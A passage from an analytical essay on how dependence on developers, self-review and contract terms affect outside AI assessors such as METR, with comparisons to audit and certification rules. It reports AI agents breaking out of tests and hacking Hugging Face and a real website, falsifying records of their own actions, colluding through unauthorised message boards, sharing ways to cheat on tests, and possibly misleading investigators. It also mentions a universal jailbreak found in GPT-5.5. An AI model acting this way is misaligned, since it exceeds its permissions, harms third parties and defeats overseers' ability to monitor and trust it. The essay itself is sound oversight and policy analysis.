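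The missing comparisons are harder to judge. METR had planned an industry-wide report before the pilot began, so it did not leave them out only to keep the companies happy. It may also have needed to avoid a ranking to get all four to take part, because a company that expected to come last would have had good reason to refuse. But some comparisons are acceptable. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) gives staff the example of saying that one developer's model did better than another's on a particular set of tasks, while warning them against sweeping statements about a company. Readers who wanted to know which company had the weakest safeguards lost more from METR's caution than those interested in the industry as a whole.

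METR's account is the most direct evidence that dependence on access can affect what an AI assessor publishes, because METR made the decisions it describes. It is evidence of minor softening. An assessor that wanted to deceive its readers would be unlikely to volunteer such an account, but only METR and the companies know exactly what METR left out.

### Narrow questions and missing evidence

METR's later reports suggest that an assessor can depend on access and still publish an important criticism. On November 5, 2026, three weeks after Anthropic announced METR's employee-like access, METR published its view that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold. In October, Anthropic had the right to veto an entire METR review of another section of the same risk report, but it redacted nothing. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes in response to Anthropic's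 comments but wrote that they had not changed any conclusion while the company checked the text.

These are good signs, but they are also what the formula predicts for findings that matter a great deal to the assessor. They are weaker evidence about the small criticisms that an assessor might drop before the developer sees a draft.

Examples of narrow questions are much easier to find. In September 2026, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, with 10 business days of access to the model and five tasks for testing its capabilities. METR examined whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It did not assess whether Anthropic had complied with any particular threshold in its policies, or whether the model was aligned, meaning that it would act as people intended. Anthropic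 could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

METR may have preferred this narrow scope, since it had little time and AI research was its main interest. It stated the limits, so readers can take them into account, which they can't do with a criticism that an assessor deleted from its draft. But the evaluation left important questions open, and readers who notice only that METR tested the model may think it covered more than it did.

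Missing evidence is a related problem. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help competitors move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which tells readers how much is missing but doesn't let them check METR's reasoning. An outside check matters here because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, METR and Anthropic's researchers were themselves uncertain how to put it together, and an independent expert might have read it differently.

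There is less reason to blame dependence for delays in publication. METR published its pilot about two months after the assessment period ended, and mentions only the week's notice to the companies as a source of delay. The Meta papers came out much later, but the researchers had an ordinary explanation. Even a shorter delay can do harm in AI, because a developer may release a model, or replace it with a more capable one, before the public learns of a problem.

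So far, there is stronger evidence that companies narrow what outsiders can examine than that assessors misstate what they find. That could be partly because softened wording, unlike a narrow scope, usually leaves no public trace. Comparing METR's private reports to the four companies with the public report would be a much better test. Someone with permission to do this could count the criticisms METR left out and check whether it treated favourable claims the same way.

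## When assessors judge work they helped to shape

An assessor with no fear of losing access may still find it hard to judge a developer fairly if it is judging its own advice. Suppose an assessor recommends a new filter to stop a model from giving dangerous help. The developer builds it, and a year later the same assessor has to say whether the developer's safeguards are good enough. If it says no, it also admits that its recommendation was poor. Arthur Andersen faced this problem, called self-review, when it audited deals it had helped Enron design.

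Embarrassment aside, an assessor that overlooked a weakness when it recommended the filter will probably overlook it again when it tests the filter. Suppose any competent assessor misses 30% of serious weaknesses. If one assessor advises and another judges, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss only 9% (30% of 30%). If the same assessor does both jobs and thinks the same way each time, it still misses 30%, however honest it is. Two assessors with similar training would overlook some of the same weaknesses, so together they would miss between 9% and 30%.

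When a developer rejects an assessor's advice, the assessor may be biased in the opposite direction. If the safeguards then fail, the assessor can say its advice was right, which gives it a reason to look a little too hard for failure.

### METR and the developers' safety policies

In September 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, published a description of "responsible scaling policies", under which a developer plans stronger safeguards for more capable models, and called them promising for reducing catastrophic risks. By February 2025 METR was keeping a list of companies with published safety policies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Many developers' policies build on METR's approach, so METR now judges companies that manage risk using a method it helped to invent.

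How much this matters depends on what METR is judging. When it reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold, the finding did not reflect badly on METR's idea, since such thresholds are meant to be crossed at some point. When it called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May, it was criticizing Anthropic's work. METR would be criticizing its own work only if it found that the whole approach fails, for example because nobody can measure dangerous abilities well enough to know when a model needs stronger safeguards.

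There is no published evidence that METR's part in designing the approach has distorted any of its verdicts. The sources show only that METR later judged work it had helped to shape, which could cause such distortion. METR has also published material that counts against the approach. In January 2025 it argued that testing models before release was not an adequate framework for managing risk, and in its June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol it admitted that it trusted neither of its estimates of the model's abilities. This is reassuring, but nobody knows what an equally skilled assessor without METR's history would have concluded.

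METR came closer to self-review in its private work with companies on their policies, which continued while it was starting to assess them. An assessor can still criticise a company for badly applying a general idea the assessor published, but it is harder for it to criticise a paragraph it helped the company write.

### Can people switch from helping to judging?

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether people who have taken one side can then judge impartially. Two of their three experiments each had 112 paid volunteers, recruited through newspaper advertisements and flyers on two university campuses.

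The volunteers worked in groups of four. One played the buyer of a company, one played the seller, and the other two were their agents. All four read the same information about the company. The buyer and seller announced what they thought it was worth, their agents endorsed or revised these figures, and the buyer and seller negotiated a price. Each agent also gave the researchers a private estimate. The researchers told the agents to make this estimate as impartial as possible, and paid them an extra $3 if it came within $3 million of $14 million, the value set by eight professors of accounting and finance.

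| | Sellers' agents, average private estimate | Buyers' agents, average private estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment varying how agents earned money | $17.6m | $9.8m |
| Experiment varying how well agents knew their side | $16.5m | $11.3m |

The small payment for accuracy did not remove the bias. It may have reduced the bias, but the researchers offered the payment to every agent, so they had no unpaid group for comparison.

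In the first of these experiments, some agents received a flat fee of $9. Others earned more if their side got a better price, or could hope for future business from their buyer or seller. These differences had no significant effect on the private estimates. Agents on the flat fee gained nothing by favouring their side but did so anyway, which suggests that an assessor can't rule out bias by refusing a developer's money. In the other experiment, it made no significant difference whether agents had chatted with the person they represented or never met them. But each combination of role and condition had only nine or ten agents, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

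The agents knew that their role had influenced them but greatly underestimated how much. In the experiment on pay, buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by $0.13 million on average, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the professors'. In the other experiment, 57% of agents bet that their estimates were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% were right.

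The remaining experiment used 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms, who had five years' experience on average. Each read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. In one, a sports shop had counted all its membership fees, including those for lifetime memberships, as this year's income. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others. Their own valuations also favoured the company more, but the difference was not statistically significant.

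These auditors had more reason than most to be careful, because they had all recently moved from Arthur Andersen after its collapse and the consent form they signed was headed "Auditor independence and bias". Still, the researchers had chosen cases without a clear right answer, so the experiment can't show which group was closer to the truth, and the auditors working for the investor may have been too strict.

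### "Moral seduction"

If bias works like this, honest intentions offer little protection, because an honest person corrects only the bias they notice. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue that most professionals who give in to a conflict of interest don't know they are doing it. They look harder for flaws in unwelcome evidence than in welcome evidence. They are also more willing to approve someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves, and an auditor's job is mostly to approve or reject what the client proposes.

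The paper calls the gradual version of this process "moral seduction" and gives an invented four-year example in which the auditor does not have to decide to be corrupt at any point before the end. In the first year, the auditor lets a client keep an accounting practice that is barely permissible. In the second, the client goes slightly further, and the auditor allows it because objecting would cast doubt on the earlier decision. In the third, the auditor approves a clear violation and hopes the client will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth, both are hiding what they did.

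Moore, Tetlock and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis about what happened at Andersen. It also explains why investigators rarely find messages in which auditors admit favouring a client, since auditors who are unaware of a bias have nothing to admit. But unbiased auditors don't write such messages either, so the lack of messages doesn't help to distinguish unconscious bias from no bias. Comparisons such as the experiment with the Big Four auditors are better evidence.

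An AI assessor could go through the same steps without having given advice. If it accepts a weak argument that one model is safe, rejecting the same argument for the next model will be awkward. A record like METR's, with three consecutive reviews agreeing with Anthropic about the level of risk, might make a later disagreement harder, though METR did disagree about the warning threshold in November 2026.

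Researchers disagree about whether such findings apply to working professionals. The volunteers were in their early twenties on average, had no professional reputation to lose and were playing a part for a few dollars. Nobody in any of the three experiments could be punished for fraud, which Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman acknowledge is perhaps the most serious limitation. They reply that a disappointed client is an immediate concern, while a lawsuit is distant and unlikely. The accounting scholar Mark Nelson was more sceptical of the case for reform. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) write in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* that Nelson wanted to trust the profession and collect more data before changing the system, while they thought doing nothing was riskier.

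The volunteers' results may also not apply to AI assessors. The volunteers were advocates, whose job was to get a good price for their side. An assessor that warns a developer about a weakness is trying to make the model safer, which the public also wants. The auditors are a closer match because nobody had asked them to argue for anyone, and the difference in their case was only eight percentage points.

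### How certifiers separate advice from judgement

Certifiers in other industries have formal rules on impartiality. A company that wants to show customers that it manages quality or information security properly can pay a certifier to check its management system, meaning its procedures for that part of the business. The certifiers work under an international standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, which lists self-review among the threats to impartiality and gives the example of a certifier auditing a system on which it had provided consultancy. Standards Malaysia's *Conformity assessment* (2017) contains the standard's 2015 text.

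The standard forbids certifiers from offering such consultancy at all. The ban covers writing a client's manuals or procedures and giving it specific advice, instructions or solutions. A certifier may still explain what a requirement means, share good practice that isn't confidential and point out opportunities for improvement. The ban "also applies to that part of government identified as the certification body", according to the clause quoted in European Accreditation's *Question 41.1 Impartiality, Cl. 5.2.5 of ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015* (2021).

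The standard treats payment by the client as a potential threat too, but allows it. METR does the reverse, refusing developers' money while giving them advice.

Under the 2011 edition, as presented by Accredia (2011), the Italian body that checks certifiers, an auditor who finds a fault must name the requirement the client has broken and give the evidence, but must "refrain from suggesting the cause of nonconformities or their solution". The client works out the cause and proposes a correction, and the certifier checks whether it works. The auditor also may not record a breach as an opportunity for improvement, which makes it harder to soften a finding by presenting it as advice.

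The European Union has a similar rule for medical devices. Before a manufacturer can sell a riskier device, an outside organisation called a notified body must assess it. Notified bodies may exchange technical information with manufacturers but may not advise them on how to comply. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Questions and answers* (2025), non-binding guidance endorsed by representatives of the member states, says these exchanges should cover "what needs to be fulfilled" rather than "how to fulfill" it. It also says manufacturers shouldn't ask open-ended questions that invite a solution.

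A notified body may not carry out even a gap analysis, a check of how far the device or paperwork falls short, before the manufacturer has formally applied. After that, everything the notified body does counts as part of the assessment, and other notified bodies find out if the manufacturer withdraws. A manufacturer therefore can't use a notified body for a private trial assessment. AI developers can often do something close to that, because their assessments have no formal starting point.

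### Stating a fault and designing its repair

Like the SEC's rule for rating agencies, these rules let an assessor say what is wrong but not how to fix it. If the fix fails, the assessor can say so without criticising its own idea. The following invented examples apply this distinction to three common kinds of AI feedback.

| Feedback | Stating the fault | Designing the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Warning about a safeguard | The filter lets through these 20 forbidden requests | Train a second filter on this set of examples |
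| Review of a test | One attempt per task may understate what the model can do | Allow ten attempts and count the best |
| Comments on a safety policy | The policy doesn't say what result would trigger stronger safeguards | Set the trigger at 60% on this test |

The warning about the safeguard is the easiest to defend. European Accreditation's *Consultancy, and the Independence of Conformity Assessment Bodies* (2020) sorts 16 activities by whether a certifier may do them. A certifier may analyse why a product failed if it delivers only a diagnosis and its technicians have promised on record not to recommend solutions. Accredia (2019) accepts penetration tests, in which testers try to break into a client's computer systems, as long as the testers propose no specific solutions. On this view, the UK AI Security Institute could report an attack on OpenAI's safeguards and later test the repaired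 version. The device rules would allow less if the institute were a notified body and OpenAI had not yet applied for an assessment.

Whether an assessor should advise on a developer's test depends on what the assessor will judge later. European Accreditation lets a certifier design a test for a client only if the certifier will not have to check the client's testing procedures afterwards. An assessor could therefore recommend ten attempts and later run its own separate tests of the model, but it should not then judge whether the developer tested the model properly. METR's recommendations on OpenAI's gpt-oss experiments would create this problem if METR later had to decide whether the revised experiments were good enough.

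Comments on a safety policy are the most delicate, because later assessments may use the policy as their standard. European Accreditation allows certifiers to help write rules for a whole profession if the interested parties take part, the results are public and the rules apply to everyone equally. METR's public description of responsible scaling policies is fairly close to this. Helping one developer choose its own trigger is closer to what the guidance forbids, such as helping a manufacturer put in place what it needs to pass.

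The distinction is hard to keep in practice. If a tester reports that a filter ignores every request written in Welsh, the repair is obvious, and the tester has more or less designed it. The 2011 certification rule partly avoids this problem by forbidding auditors to suggest even the cause of a failure, but developers are then more likely to fix only the listed failures.

A strict ban could also do more harm in AI than in ordinary certification. A factory that fails an audit can hire a consultant who has no connection to the certifier, but assessors who defeat a developer's safeguard may know more about repairing it than anyone else outside the developer's staff.

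## How contracts control what is examined and published

An honest assessor can still leave the public misinformed if its contract keeps it from seeing the worst evidence or publishing what it finds. The assessor and the developer usually agree in advance on which questions the assessor will answer, which dates and records it will examine, how long it has and what it may publish. The developer has more bargaining power because it holds the models and the records.

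### OpenAI's publication clauses

In November 2025 OpenAI published what it called illustrative excerpts from its agreements with outside bodies that assess its models before release. Under these clauses, an assessor may use its results for research and academic publication if the use is not commercial. The assessor needs OpenAI's written permission to disclose the company's confidential information and OpenAI's written approval for any publication.

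The clauses are stricter than they first appear because confidential information includes the assessor's own work product, as well as unreleased models and all their outputs. A model counts as unreleased if the public can't use that version on the day the assessor wants to publish. Waiting for the launch may therefore allow the assessor to publish some results. But assessors often test early versions that the public never gets, and results from those could stay confidential indefinitely.

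The terms of the agreement are confidential as well, so an assessor that had to cut a passage to get approval might be unable to tell readers that OpenAI had the right to demand the cut. OpenAI partly solved this problem by publishing the excerpts, which show that its contracts can require approval.

One excerpt is looser. It uses different names for the parties, so it may come from another contract. It ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and leaves researchers free to publish academic work based on publicly available versions. Two years is a long time in this field, where OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol in less than one. The excerpt also allows disclosures that a law or court requires, though the assessor must try to limit them. None of the excerpts lets an assessor warn the public on its own initiative about a danger it has found in an unreleased model,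 although other parts of the contracts may.

OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and to check facts. Both are good reasons, because a careless report could teach criminals how to get past a safeguard, and a developer can often spot mistakes that an outsider would miss. But the published clause doesn't limit OpenAI to these reasons or set a deadline for a reply, so OpenAI could refuse a report because it was embarrassing, or approve it only after the model was on sale.

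OpenAI's account contains no evidence that it has done either. It cites reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular, all published after OpenAI reviewed them. These show that OpenAI does approve reports, but an outsider would also need to see the drafts, and any reports that assessors abandoned, to know how OpenAI uses its power.

### Approval, redaction and the redaction summary statement

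The four developers in METR's 2026 pilot could redact their own non-public information but had no right to approve the public report. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements.

A right to approve a report can give a developer much more control than a right to redact it. Suppose an assessor reads a developer's internal logs and concludes that the developer's monitoring misses half of all dangerous actions. With a right of approval, the developer can block the whole report. If it can only redact, it may remove the figure and the description of the logs, but the assessor can still write that it found the monitoring inadequate. Readers can't check that conclusion against the evidence, but having it is still better than having no report.

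This protection depends on how the contract defines confidential information. If the definition includes the assessor's own work product, as in OpenAI's excerpts, a right to redact confidential information could extend to the assessor's conclusion. An assessor would be wise to settle the definition before reading anything.

METR uses a redaction summary statement to tell readers about important redactions, as it did in the pilot. It tries to agree with the developer on how to describe what was removed. If they can't agree, METR can qualify the statement, so readers know that something important is missing even if they don't know what. Since a qualified statement looks bad, the developer has a reason to accept an honest description.

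The statement covers only what the assessor considers important to its own conclusions, and a reader with a different question might have cared much more about the missing passage. It also can't cover records that the developer never handed over or questions that the assessor agreed not to ask.

### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On July 29 OpenAI (2026) announced that it was working with METR and another AI safety group, Redwood Research, on an outside assessment of the models' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is Redwood's chief scientist. OpenAI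 agreed at the start that the three could describe the scope and main terms of their work, so more is known about this contract than is usual.

The parties agreed on seven questions:

- Which models took part?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- How did they reason?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they work together?
- Did the test itself contribute to the misbehaviour?

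OpenAI asked for the question about the test. The others closely resemble questions that METR had already proposed for such investigations.

OpenAI's question was sensible. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the required way, and agents with impossible tasks had more reason to look for ways to cheat. But the question also drew attention to a mistake by the outside experts who had built the test. The agreement excluded the most awkward questions about OpenAI's own performance, such as whether its safeguards were effective, how far the security breach went, and whether its investigation and planned repairs were adequate.

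It also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a broader pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. After the incident, The Decoder reported, METR had urged companies to investigate how agents' motives arise from training and deployment, ideally with independent researchers doing or at least reviewing the work.

OpenAI chose the period to be investigated, June 26 to July 13. It said that a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems on June 26, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on July 13. The investigators' evidence supported the end date, but checking the start date was out of scope. The period left out agents' unauthorised communication during training since May, and an intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure that continued after July 13. Nearly all the records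 the investigators reviewed dated from July 7 or later.

### How the investigators got more data

OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts (records of individual agents' work) that OpenAI had selected. They asked for more, and OpenAI eventually invited them back twice, for a total of six days on site.

| Visit | Transcripts available by the end | How complete the set was |
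|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 285 | Too uncertain for confident conclusions |
| August 5–6 | About 285 | Only a minority of the activity related to the attack |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | Agents in the set produced well over 95% of relevant message board activity |

After the first visit, the investigators sent OpenAI a proposal for broader data. They also offered to carry on without it, as long as they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose to carry on without the data, saying it would need substantial time to assemble everything. In their next draft, the investigators warned that they might be missing important events. They had picked messages between agents at random, and had traced only three of the 15 about the attack to their authors.

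OpenAI then searched more carefully and found six of the 15. It also repeated the analysis on a larger sample, estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the activity, and collected a much fuller set. This is a good argument for letting a developer comment on a draft, because OpenAI corrected an estimate and helped fix the problem behind it. The right to publish the gaps probably helped the investigators too, because OpenAI could either supply more data or let the public learn that most of it was missing.

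For the last visit, OpenAI selected transcripts by searching for agents that had used the main message board, a simple method similar to one the investigators had outlined. The investigators tested the new set by drawing 100 random messages, and they identified likely authors for 99. They learned only during this visit that some agents had falsified parts of the records of their own actions. If OpenAI had insisted on the original two days, it would still have kept to the agreement, and the public would have had a less alarming report.

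Even then, the investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and depended on what the company gave them. They spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth, but they could not run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had also locked its own researchers out of that model after the incident. The investigators finished writing away from OpenAI's offices, so they could not recheck some details against the records and marked several anecdotes as uncertain.

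OpenAI paid Wijk and colleagues no fee but gave them free use of its models, which they estimated was worth about $400,000. They used the models to analyse the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens, and OpenAI raised their usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, reported their warning that relying on AI could weaken the investigation. They mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the agents in the incident. Its analysis often favoured the agents it was reviewing, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them, but they said the work would have been impossible in the time available without AI.

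The credits probably did little to reduce METR's independence, since its donors could presumably have paid for them, but no donor could have bought the transcripts.

### What OpenAI removed

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. The investigators' private version contained more than 100 quotations from the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 to protect its intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the unreleased model. The investigators wrote in their redaction summary statement that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted.

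OpenAI's comments went beyond redaction, and in response the investigators made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. A redaction summary statement does not cover such changes. A softer adjective may change how worried a reader is, even though it removes no information. The investigators disclosed that they had made these edits, but nobody else can judge how much they mattered without the drafts.

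They also admitted that judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction were affected by knowing that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate the next serious incident. They stood by their conclusions. METR made a similar admission about its pilot, but here the worry extended to whether developers would allow such investigations at all.

### Was the investigation independent?

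Many critics thought OpenAI's terms for METR's investigation were too restrictive. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, said they had made a genuinely independent investigation impossible (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). He compared it to a plane crash inquiry in which the wreckage is already gone and the investigators have only days to read thousands of pages of logs. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wrote to OpenAI that he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope". David Krueger of the University of Montreal said METR's access was entirely at OpenAI's discretion, and wanted dozens of investigators from organisations not cultivating a relationship with the company.

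Others were concerned mainly about the investigation's limits. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, found the incident's details scary but the investigation's limits "terrifying". Commentators Arnold and Llerena, quoted by Common Dreams, called for a federal body that could compel documents and testimony and work with experts such as METR.

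Wildeford's comparison fits the time limit better than it fits the evidence the investigators had. By the third visit, they had a nearly complete set of transcripts for the attack and had tested its completeness themselves. They also published findings unfavorable to OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart communicated with one another, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the agents aimed to tamper with the records of their actions. In a personal post that week on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called the incident "a major warning shot" and possibly the last one. METR had told reporters that the exercise set an excellent precedent (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

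These findings are good evidence that the investigators were candid about the agents, but weaker evidence of how candid they would have been about OpenAI, because the agreement kept them from judging its safeguards or its response. The most damaging account of both came from OpenAI, which said, Forlini reports, that its monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test and that it did not learn of the breach until about a week afterwards. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was out of scope. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* names the security company CrowdStrike among outside advisers OpenAI engaged to validate key findings.

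The case against the narrow scope grew stronger in September, when researchers calling themselves the Nightingale collective reported that OpenAI's agents had also spent about two months using a German programming wiki as a message board, where they shared ways to cheat on tests. OpenAI had not disclosed this publicly. Nolan reports that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks. OpenAI replied that the incident was similar to ones it had already disclosed and that the industry had no standard for reporting them.

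Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, wrote that OpenAI had excluded the wiki from what METR and Redwood could investigate. The agreed scope did leave it out, but that doesn't prove OpenAI set the limits to keep the investigators away from it, since the investigation concerned a different incident. The scope also excluded the question of a broader pattern, which might well have led them to the wiki. They came close in a footnote, where they reported hearing from several researchers that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, but they had no mandate to follow this up. The Nightingale researchers could investigate without a mandate because the agents had left more than 15,000 edits on a public website.

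The investigation therefore deserves a fair amount of trust on the seven questions, because the investigators tested their data and published unwelcome answers. But it was not an independent inquiry into how OpenAI had let the attack happen, because OpenAI decided which parts of its conduct outsiders could examine, and the investigators could not change that by being honest.

### GPT-5.5's final safeguards

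A contract can also leave an assessor testing something other than what the public receives. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5's safeguards after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, and that its own testing with outsiders had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak for cyberattacks. But the institute could not verify the final configuration, as Shakeel Hashim pointed out in Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

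Hashim argued that the public had to take OpenAI's word that the repairs had worked, and that voluntary testing has limited value if the testers can't check the repaired system and the company doesn't have to listen to them. Hashim acknowledged that the repairs may have worked, and OpenAI could also monitor users and ban suspicious accounts. But the institute had tested a version that OpenAI said it had since fixed. A reader who knew only that the institute had tested GPT-5.5 might think it had approved the safeguards used at release, when it had actually broken an earlier set.

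A contract could deal with this by giving the assessor the final configuration and enough time to attack it again before launch. If the developer would not wait, the contract could at least give the assessor the right to state which version it examined and whether it checked the repairs, wherever the developer mentions the test. That would take the developer little time and prevent the most misleading use of the assessor's name.

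### OpenAI's review of outside testing

Developers sometimes have good reasons to control how outsiders test their models. On August 4, 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had gone beyond the intended limits of cybersecurity tests at two outside assessors. One, the UK AI Security Institute, had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off safeguards to measure their full ability. At the other, Irregular, a configuration mistake had connected a supposedly isolated test to the internet, and a model broke into a real website.

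OpenAI announced that it would review its approach to outside testing over the following weeks. The review would cover how it identifies riskier tests, agrees on their scope, and decides on requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. It would also cover isolation, the handling of passwords and other credentials, monitoring, conditions for stopping a test, and how quickly the parties tell each other about incidents. The announcement did not yet change the terms of access.

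Faster notification would be an easy improvement. The UK institute spotted the activity on July 28 and contained it within about an hour, but did not tell OpenAI until August 3. An assessor that expects developers to be open about their failures should report its own promptly, and a contractual deadline would make that easier to enforce.

Control over safeguards and internet access is more delicate. If OpenAI refused those requests too readily, assessors might mistake a model held back by safeguards for one that lacked dangerous abilities. OpenAI said it wanted to preserve rigorous independent evaluation. One way to do so would be to set security requirements in advance, grant access to any assessor that meets them, and give written reasons for each refusal, which the assessor may publish. Otherwise a developer could refuse an inconvenient test on security grounds, and outsiders would struggle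 to tell whether the security risk was real.

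## Rules that separate advice from assessment

An assessor may have little say over a developer's terms of access, but it can set its own rules. It can refuse to advise the companies it judges, keep staff off assessments of companies whose shares they own, and tell readers about any remaining ties. Assessors can also adopt such rules together, so that strict assessors don't lose work to lax ones.

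Brundage and colleagues recommend most of these safeguards, which they borrow mainly from finance and information security. They also warn that the popular rule against making payment depend on the result is not enough. An auditor paid a fixed fee might still believe that it will get more work, or keep its access, only if its findings are favourable.

### Banning advice

The most direct protection against self-review is to ban assessors from advising the companies they assess. American auditors work under a partial ban and certifiers under a fuller one. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* uses the audit rules to argue that AI assessors should not sell advice or repairs to companies they evaluate. Brundage and colleagues also want strict boundaries between auditing and consulting.

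A ban on selling advice would not affect METR, which does not charge developers for its recommendations. But an assessor can be just as attached to a recommendation it gave for free as to one it sold. A ban meant to keep assessors from reviewing their own advice would have to cover free advice too, and developers would lose the fast repairs that such advice makes possible.

A narrower rule, like the one European certifiers follow when they design tests for clients, would only stop an assessor from judging the work it advised on. If METR had helped a developer write the part of its safety policy on automated research, another assessor would judge that part, and METR could still test the developer's models. This would preserve most of the advice, but the developer would have to give two assessors good access, and somebody would have to record who had advised on what.

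SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, limits what developers can learn from its tests. It reports overall scores, so a developer can't tell which tasks its model failed and train for them, and it doesn't share the solutions to its private tests. It also withholds some tasks entirely to check for tuning, much as Epoch AI planned to do with some of its maths solutions. But a developer that knows only that its model scored 60% has less information to help it fix a real problem.

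### Separating teams

An organisation could also both advise and assess developers, but give the two jobs to different people. METR already limits which staff know about some projects, mainly to prevent leaks, and similar limits could separate people who had advised a developer from the team assessing it.

The UK has tried a version of this with its largest audit firms. The construction company Carillion collapsed in January 2018, less than a year after its auditor, KPMG, approved its accounts. In July 2020 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates British auditors, published principles for "operational separation". Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC agreed to implement them by June 2024. Each remained a single firm, but its audit practice got separate accounts and a board with a majority of independent members. Under the principles, audit partners also should not persistently take more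 profit than the audit practice earned.

The last rule limits how much an audit partner can share in consulting profits. This gives the partner less personal reason to please a client that might buy consulting, though the firm still wants those profits.

The FRC's inspectors gave the large firms' audits better grades in the first years of the change. But the FRC was also imposing heavy fines for past failures, and the firms were spending more on quality and dropping some risky clients. Since all four firms separated at about the same time, there was no similar unseparated firm to compare them with. The better grades are therefore weak evidence that separation worked. Baghai and Becker's findings are more discouraging, since the Indian rating agencies they studied gave their consulting customers higher ratings despite having firewalls.

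Separating the advisory and assessment teams works best against self-review, because the people writing the assessment did not give the advice. It does less to address dependence on access, because METR's assessors would know that a harsh report might end their colleagues' work with a developer, even if the two teams never spoke.

Separate teams would also stretch a small organisation. METR lists 27 technical staff on its website, not counting its leaders. If it split them into an advice team and an assessment team for each of the four developers in its 2026 pilot, each team would have three or four people. That may be enough for some work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026 testing how it monitored its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.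 But a small team would struggle to cover a whole company, and could easily lose an important skill if one person left.

### Shares and recusal

An assessor's staff may own shares in a company they are judging, often because they used to work there. Apollo Research recuses anyone it considers to have a financial interest in a company from any part in evaluating it. *Key Institutional Considerations* supports a rule that also covers people whose immediate family own the company's shares directly.

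Brundage and colleagues say a lead auditor should own no shares directly in the company being audited, while other team members may take part if they disclose what they own. They accept this compromise because many experts on frontier AI own shares in developers, and excluding all of them might leave too few auditors. Many developers are also private companies, so former employees may find it hard to sell their shares at short notice.

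A rule that covers only shares in the company under assessment also leaves out shares in its rivals. A researcher assessing Anthropic who owns $500,000 of OpenAI shares might gain a little if a harsh report sent Anthropic's customers to OpenAI. Assessors could bar their staff from owning shares in any frontier developer. That rule would be simple to explain and check, but it would exclude more of the people they want to hire.

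Recusal works only if a conflict of interest is limited to particular people. METR can take a researcher who owns Anthropic shares off an Anthropic report, but it can't take off everyone who would suffer if Anthropic ended METR's access, because that is most of its staff.

### Caps on income from one client

A cap on the share of an assessor's income that can come from any one client makes it easier for the assessor to survive losing that client. Brundage and colleagues say audit firms should avoid material dependence on a single client, which other fields often define as getting 10% or 15% of annual fees from that client. They doubt that these thresholds would suit AI, because there are so few frontier developers.

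If an assessor got all its income from four developers in equal shares, each would provide 25%. To bring each one below 15%, the assessor would need more than 40% of its income from elsewhere, such as governments, donors or smaller AI companies. That could be difficult for a small specialist. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many assessors are small enough to be vulnerable to financial dependence on the companies they evaluate.

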